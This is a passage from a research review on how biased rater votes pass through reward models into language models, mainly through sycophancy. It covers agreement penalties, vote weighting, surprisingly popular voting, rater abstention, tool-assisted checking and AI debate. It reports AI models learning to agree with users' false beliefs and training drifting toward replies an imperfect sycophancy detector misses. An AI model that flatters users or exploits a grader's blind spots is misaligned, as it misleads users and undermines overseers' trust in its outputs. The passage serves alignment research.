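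None of these tests changes the votes, so they cannot show that biased votes caused the biased scores. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did change the votes, although they studied gender stereotypes instead of sycophancy. They took comparisons of job recommendations and flipped a growing share of the labels towards the stereotypical job for a man or a woman. Language models trained with ordinary reward models then made more stereotypical recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. The original labels came from AI models, but the experiment shows directly that a lean in the labels can pass through the reward model into a language model's behaviour.

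### Penalising agreement

If the votes can't be corrected, a developer can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

corrected score = r − λA, where λ = (1/s) · ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative.

This is the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement, and of all the ways to do that, it changes the trained model least. In the 60–40 example, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the gap, and the model still agrees half the time. The penalty prevents amplification but does not remove the sycophancy the model already had. Where the reward favours correction, λ is zero and training can still reduce agreement. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which holds agreement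 steady only on average.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty's main weakness is that it requires a detector that can tell whether the user's belief is false and whether a reply endorses it. Endorsement can be hard to detect when a reply never states it and only selects facts that support the user's belief.

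Training also tends to push the model toward whatever the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing reply in ten. In the 60–40 example at strength 5, the trained model would agree 62 per cent of the time despite the penalty, and the detector would miss nearly half of those agreeing replies. At strength 10, the model would agree 87 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited penalty on the replies the detector catches would lower this only to 85 per cent.

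Gaebler and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained three models with a sycophancy penalty. Their reward was a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours, most of them taken from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They fitted the initial weights to each model's own rankings of replies. For one model, Gemma, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the document explicitly discourages it. Ordinary reward scores would not have shown this, but here the researchers could read the weight and change it.

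They then asked the trained models to rate the same text after a user said they liked it or disliked it. A larger penalty brought the two ratings much closer together for all three models, including on a type of text left out of training. A grader detected sycophancy by comparing each reply with replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Some difference between the ratings remained, partly because the grader was imprecise. If it underestimates a reply's sycophancy, that reply can still be ranked first even under a heavy penalty. The researchers trained the models on the best of a fixed set of replies, so they did not test whether longer reinforcement learning would exploit the grader's mistakes.

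A penalty on one feature may also push training towards another that raters like. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a small Llama model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

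A penalty on agreement could have a similar side effect, making answers longer. Lamparth and colleagues examined about 14,000 AI replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. They did not test whether penalising agreement lengthens answers, but they recommend that developers measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own answers, whichever of these they set out to correct. Tests on a fixed set of answers can't show how further training will change the model's answers.

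### Biases that come from the raters' work

Developers can penalise only the biases they know about, and some biases may have nothing to do with the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who gave inconsistent judgments. In the two datasets they studied, the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so it did not cancel out as random error would. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Without gold labels, nobody can tell which verdicts were better, and the removed raters may have differed in their values as well as their consistency.

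Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could produce such a lean. Raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If this strain affected 20 per cent of judgments and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply in those judgments, an even split would become 53–47 in its favour. This would happen even if every rater voted independently, and collecting more votes under the same conditions would not change it.

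The shift adds only 0.12 to the score gap, but at strength 5 it would raise the share of comforting replies from 50 to 65 per cent. It would also be hard to notice, because raters who share an employer and a schedule may make similar errors, and their votes would then contain less information than the same number of independent votes. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their votes contain only about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The standard error of a vote share near one half is then about 7 percentage points, more than twice the size of the shift.

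Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation or the effect of strain among RLHF raters. The evidence that such work is distressing comes mostly from people who moderate harmful content rather than compare chatbot answers. A direct test would check whether the same raters choose validating replies more often as they see more distressing material. That requires records of who judged what and when, which developers rarely publish.

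## Getting correct verdicts from raters who lean the wrong way

Adding raters can't correct the verdict on a misleading question, so a remedy has to change either how a developer counts the votes or how likely each rater is to be right. Style control, counterfactual training examples and the penalty on agreement all adjust scores for a bias the developer has already identified. Other methods try to make the verdict itself correct.

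### Weighting votes and reversing them

Suppose one of two answers, A and B, is correct, each is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one, and raters vote independently. A rater with competence p votes for A with probability p if A is correct and 1 − p if B is. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

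log odds that A is correct = Σ xᵢ · ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

Here pᵢ is the competence of rater i, and xᵢ is 1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. A developer who picks A whenever the sum is positive always picks the more likely answer, so ln(p/(1 − p)) is the best weight for a vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for questions with more than two options.

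Romaniega Sancho gives an example with two experts who are each right 90 per cent of the time and three other voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. An ordinary majority of the five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than one expert alone. Giving the experts' votes more weight raises this to 92.7 per cent, because the experts decide whenever they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

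The weight is zero at a competence of one half and negative below it. At 0.3 it is −0.85, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. If a developer knows that every rater has competence 0.3 on a class of questions, the best rule is to reverse the majority verdict. A majority of 11 such raters is right 8 per cent of the time, so the reversed verdict is right 92 per cent of the time.

We cannot tell from the votes alone whether raters have competence 0.3 or 0.7. Two raters with competences p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which stays the same if we replace p and q with 1 − p and 1 − q. Raters at 0.3 therefore agree with one another as often as raters at 0.7. Ai and colleagues use how often voters agree to estimate competence without gold labels, but they have to assume that no voter is worse than chance.

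When four AI models judged pairs of AI answers, weighting their votes raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 per cent. The researchers also picked out multiple-choice questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer. On those questions, the majority vote was right 17 per cent of the time and the weighted vote was right 25 per cent of the time, so most verdicts were still wrong.

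A developer with gold labels can measure raters' competence on a sample and, if it is below one half, reverse the majority on new questions of the same kind. But the developer must be able to recognise that kind of question without knowing the answer, which rules out a class such as "comparisons in which the longer answer is wrong". Even then, a pooled average below one half doesn't guarantee that reversal helps, because competence may vary within the class. Suppose raters have competence 0.1 on 40 per cent of the questions and 0.7 on the rest. The pooled average is 0.46, but a majority of 11 raters is right on 55 per cent of the questions, and reversing it would lower accuracy to 45 per cent. On the questions where competence is 0.7, accuracy would fall from 92 per cent to 8 per cent.

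A less drastic option is to change the share of votes an answer needs to win. In the Chatbot Arena data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, voters chose a reply that wrongly agreed with the user 55 per cent of the time. When the user was right, they chose the reply that sided with the user over one that wrongly challenged them 74 per cent of the time. With many voters, a majority vote would side with the user in both cases, and reversing it would side against the user in both. But suppose every question produced one of those two splits and users were right half the time. With 101 voters, a developer who required about 65 per cent of the votes before siding with the user would get both kinds of question right about 98 per cent of the time. The developer would need gold labels to set the threshold but not to apply it to new questions. Real questions vary much more than these two splits,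 so the gain would be smaller.

Measurement error also matters, because a competence estimated at 0.45 from 100 votes could easily be 0.52. Romaniega Sancho gives every voter a weight of at least one, partly because negative weights would reverse people's votes in an election. Such weights can make a panel more accurate if it includes enough competent raters, but they cannot help when everyone has competence 0.3. Neither paper tests reversal on real raters.

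### Asking raters to predict the vote

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that requires no gold labels. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted, even if it gets fewer than half.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them. Those who say no tend to expect most others to make the mistake. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so "no" wins.

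Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question that most people get right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In their simple models of the two questions, the votes and the voters' confidence are identical.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
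| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No rule based only on votes and confidence could get both questions right, because those figures are the same for both, but people's predictions of how others will vote differ. In the Philadelphia model, 95 per cent of people would say yes if the city were the capital, and 67 per cent say yes when it isn't. A yes voter, who is two thirds sure, predicts that ⅔ × 95 + ⅓ × 67, or about 86 per cent, will say yes. A no voter gives more weight to the lower figure and predicts 71 per cent. The average prediction is 81 per cent, well above the 67 per cent who actually say yes.

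The same reasoning works for any question that fits the model. Nobody is certain which answer is correct, so every prediction lies between the vote shares that the two possibilities would produce. The correct answer's actual share is at the top of that range, so it is always higher than predicted. This holds even when competence is below one half, as it is here at 0.33.

The model assumes that people know roughly how the vote would split in each case and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The correct answer must also get more votes than it would if it were wrong, and there must be enough voters to measure its share. Prelec and colleagues add that the rule finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, which can still be wrong. It would not help the jurors whose only evidence is misleading security footage.

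The surprisingly popular method relies on people who know the right answer also realising that others don't. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose a reply that endorses a misconception, and they expect 80 per cent of raters to do the same. If the raters who choose the correction expect 65 per cent to choose the wrong reply, the average prediction for the wrong reply is 74 per cent. Its actual share is lower, so the correction wins. But if they assume that others think as they do and expect only 20 per cent to choose the wrong reply, the average prediction is 56 per cent. The wrong reply is then more popular than predicted, so it wins.

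In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 per cent fewer on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge. Only the general-knowledge study used participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. People predicted a nearly even split on most of its questions, which gave the rule little chance to overturn a majority.

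The study of art prices is a clear case of competence below one half. Art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the panel's majority vote had only a 10 per cent chance. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so adding up their votes counted the same knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule compensated by accepting a high price once about 25 per cent of the panel voted for it.

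Later tests on predictions of future events found much smaller gains. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) describe three in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, students who scored well on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
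| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, participants who scored well on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly keen followers | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better among knowledgeable people, but the largest gain in the table amounts to three or four elections out of 110. Football results also depend on luck, so there may be no informed minority for the rule to find.

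The rule works better on rankings with a known answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extended it from single questions to ordered lists. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from people who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price, most of whom also predicted how others would rank them. Combining votes with these predictions produced rankings closer to the truth than votes alone did. They suggest using such data to train reward models, but their data contain no AI answers.

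Ai and colleagues analysed the rule with AI models as the voters and found that it did worse than a majority vote. In a simulation with four voters whose accuracies ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, the rule was right 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with 85 per cent for the majority. They calculated each model's predictions from how often the models' answers coincided, rather than asking the models for them. They also assumed that the models' errors were independent and that no model was worse than chance, which excludes the misleading questions the rule was designed for.

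None of these studies used human judgments of AI answers. The rule has overturned wrong majorities on capitals and art prices, so it is worth trying on comparisons in which one reply endorses a common misconception. The main difficulty would be collecting enough votes. In the Philadelphia model, the gap between the predicted and actual shares is 14 percentage points, but with five raters the standard error of the actual share is 21 points.

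### Letting raters abstain

A rater who is probably wrong could help by not voting. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for voters who learn how reliable they are and then decide whether to vote. Each voter first completes a series of practice tasks and finds out after each one whether their answer was right. The voter's competence stays fixed, but their estimate of it becomes more accurate. They vote on the final question only if the estimated probability that their competence is above one half exceeds a chosen threshold.

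For example, suppose a voter first considers every competence from 0 to 1 equally likely, then gets three of five practice tasks right. The voter should now be about 66 per cent sure of being more accurate than a coin flip. That is enough to vote if the threshold is 50 per cent, but not if it is 75 per cent.

Karge simulated groups in which half the voters had competence 0.35 and half 0.75. Groups whose members could abstain were right more often than groups in which everyone voted, unless the threshold was so high that many of the better voters also abstained. Abstention can also raise the average competence of those who vote from below one half to above it. Suppose two thirds of raters have competence 0.35 and one third have 0.75, an average of 0.48. With 19 practice tasks and a threshold of 50 per cent, about 9 per cent of the weaker raters and 99 per cent of the stronger ones would vote,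 and the average competence of those voting would be 0.69.

Karge's theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it assumes that average competence is above one half before anyone abstains. If it is, and competent voters don't become too reluctant to vote, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

Misplaced initial confidence does little harm if raters then get feedback. In one simulation, Karge made the weaker voters start out optimistic and the stronger ones pessimistic, and abstention still helped. Feedback on the wrong kind of question is a more serious problem. Raters who were right on 80 per cent of ordinary practice questions would nearly all vote on a misleading question where they had only a 30 per cent chance of being right. Practice results identify weak raters, but a good rater can't tell from them that a particular question misleads almost everyone.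 The practice set would have to include misleading questions, and raters would have to track their results on those separately.

Without feedback, people are poor judges of when to abstain. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested 30 difficult two-option questions on 90 students. Average accuracy was 47 per cent, but average confidence was 64 per cent. On one question, only 19 per cent were right. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is probably larger than usual, but these are the questions on which abstention needs to work.

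People also tend to be more confident in an answer that most others share. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reviews evidence for this pattern in several domains and attributes it to people drawing on the same cues. On a misleading question, the raters who doubt their answers may therefore be the ones who are right. If competence is 0.40, and 40 per cent of the raters with the correct answer abstain but only 20 per cent of the others do, competence among the remaining raters falls to 0.33.

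Abstention therefore requires practice tasks that have gold labels and resemble the real tasks. Karge supports the method with proofs and simulations, and leaves testing it on language models for later work.

### Giving raters a way to check

A developer can try to raise low competence, rather than work around it, by giving raters better evidence. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on AI annotators, which are language models that do a rater's job. For long factual answers, their system split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for each one, and gave the results to a model that chose the better answer.

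The researchers had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts, then inserted one to three factual errors, such as a wrong date or name, into one of them. The unaltered answer was the gold label. Three human annotators chose it 77 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The best AI annotators with tools chose it about 80 or 81 per cent of the time. The human annotators declared a tie in 18 per cent of cases, and counting each tie as half right would lower their score to about 72 per cent.

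Tools didn't account for all of the AI annotators' accuracy. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o improved from 63 to 81 per cent when it had the tools, but with a more detailed prompt it scored 78 per cent without them and 80 with them. The people scored well above 50 per cent on average, and the study did not give them the system's search results, so it doesn't show how much such a tool would help human raters.

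Running code raised the accuracy of two AI annotators from below one half to above it. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to 310 programming competition problems with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. Without tools, the AI annotators chose the correct program only 26 to 42 per cent of the time, possibly because language models favour text like their own. Running the code raised one annotator's accuracy from 38 to 72 per cent and a weaker one's from 31 to 71 per cent.

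Checking with tools did not always help. On hard arithmetic problems, the best annotator without tools beat every version that used them, and on simple coding tasks the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. These annotators used older models, but a wrong or irrelevant tool result can mislead any judge who trusts it.

For people, the clearest evidence comes from the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. Seeing the board raised people's competence on wrong placements from 0.22 to 0.70, though they also accepted fewer correct ones. Raters can be given a tool or a better view of the evidence without anyone knowing their bias in advance, but the claim they judge must be one that can be checked. This is usually possible for a program but often not for advice about a quarrel.

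### Debate between models

Many raters lack the time or knowledge to find the flaw in an answer, even with a search engine. In a debate, a second model argues against the answer, so it may point out the flaw for them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could not see the story but could see whether the debaters' quotations matched it word for word.

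The researchers compared debate to advice from a single model that argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| Help available to the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges of debates did almost as well as people with access to the story, who had scored 89 per cent on hard questions from the same collection. Khan and colleagues expect people with access to the story to score at least that high on the questions in their study, because they used only questions that everyone working without a time limit had answered correctly. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side arguing for the correct answer more than the other side. When a single adviser replaced the debate, greater persuasiveness made AI judges less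 accurate.

The truth-versus-style model suggests why. When two copies of one AI model argue in the same manner, their answers are equally polished, so the pull of style largely cancels. The pull of truth grows if the honest debater can point to evidence that the other cannot rebut. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, for example, an opponent could have supplied the missing context for a misleading quotation.

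Later work supports the concern about single advisers. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five questions with a chatbot that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent and 48 per cent. Arguing for the truth gave the chatbot an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

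In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an AI judge was harder to fool when it saw criticisms of a solution, which suggests that the opposing argument also helps during training. But neither that experiment nor the one by Khan and colleagues shows debate raising human competence from below one half. Without help, Khan's human judges were already right 60 per cent of the time, and the AI judges' 48 per cent was close to guessing. The judges also had no reason to hold firm beliefs about an unfamiliar story. A debate about a common misconception would be harder to judge, because the debater on the wrong side could appeal to what the judge already believed. Researchers could test whether debate still helps by having two models debate misconceptions on which most raters chose the sycophantic reply, then counting how often new raters choose the correction.
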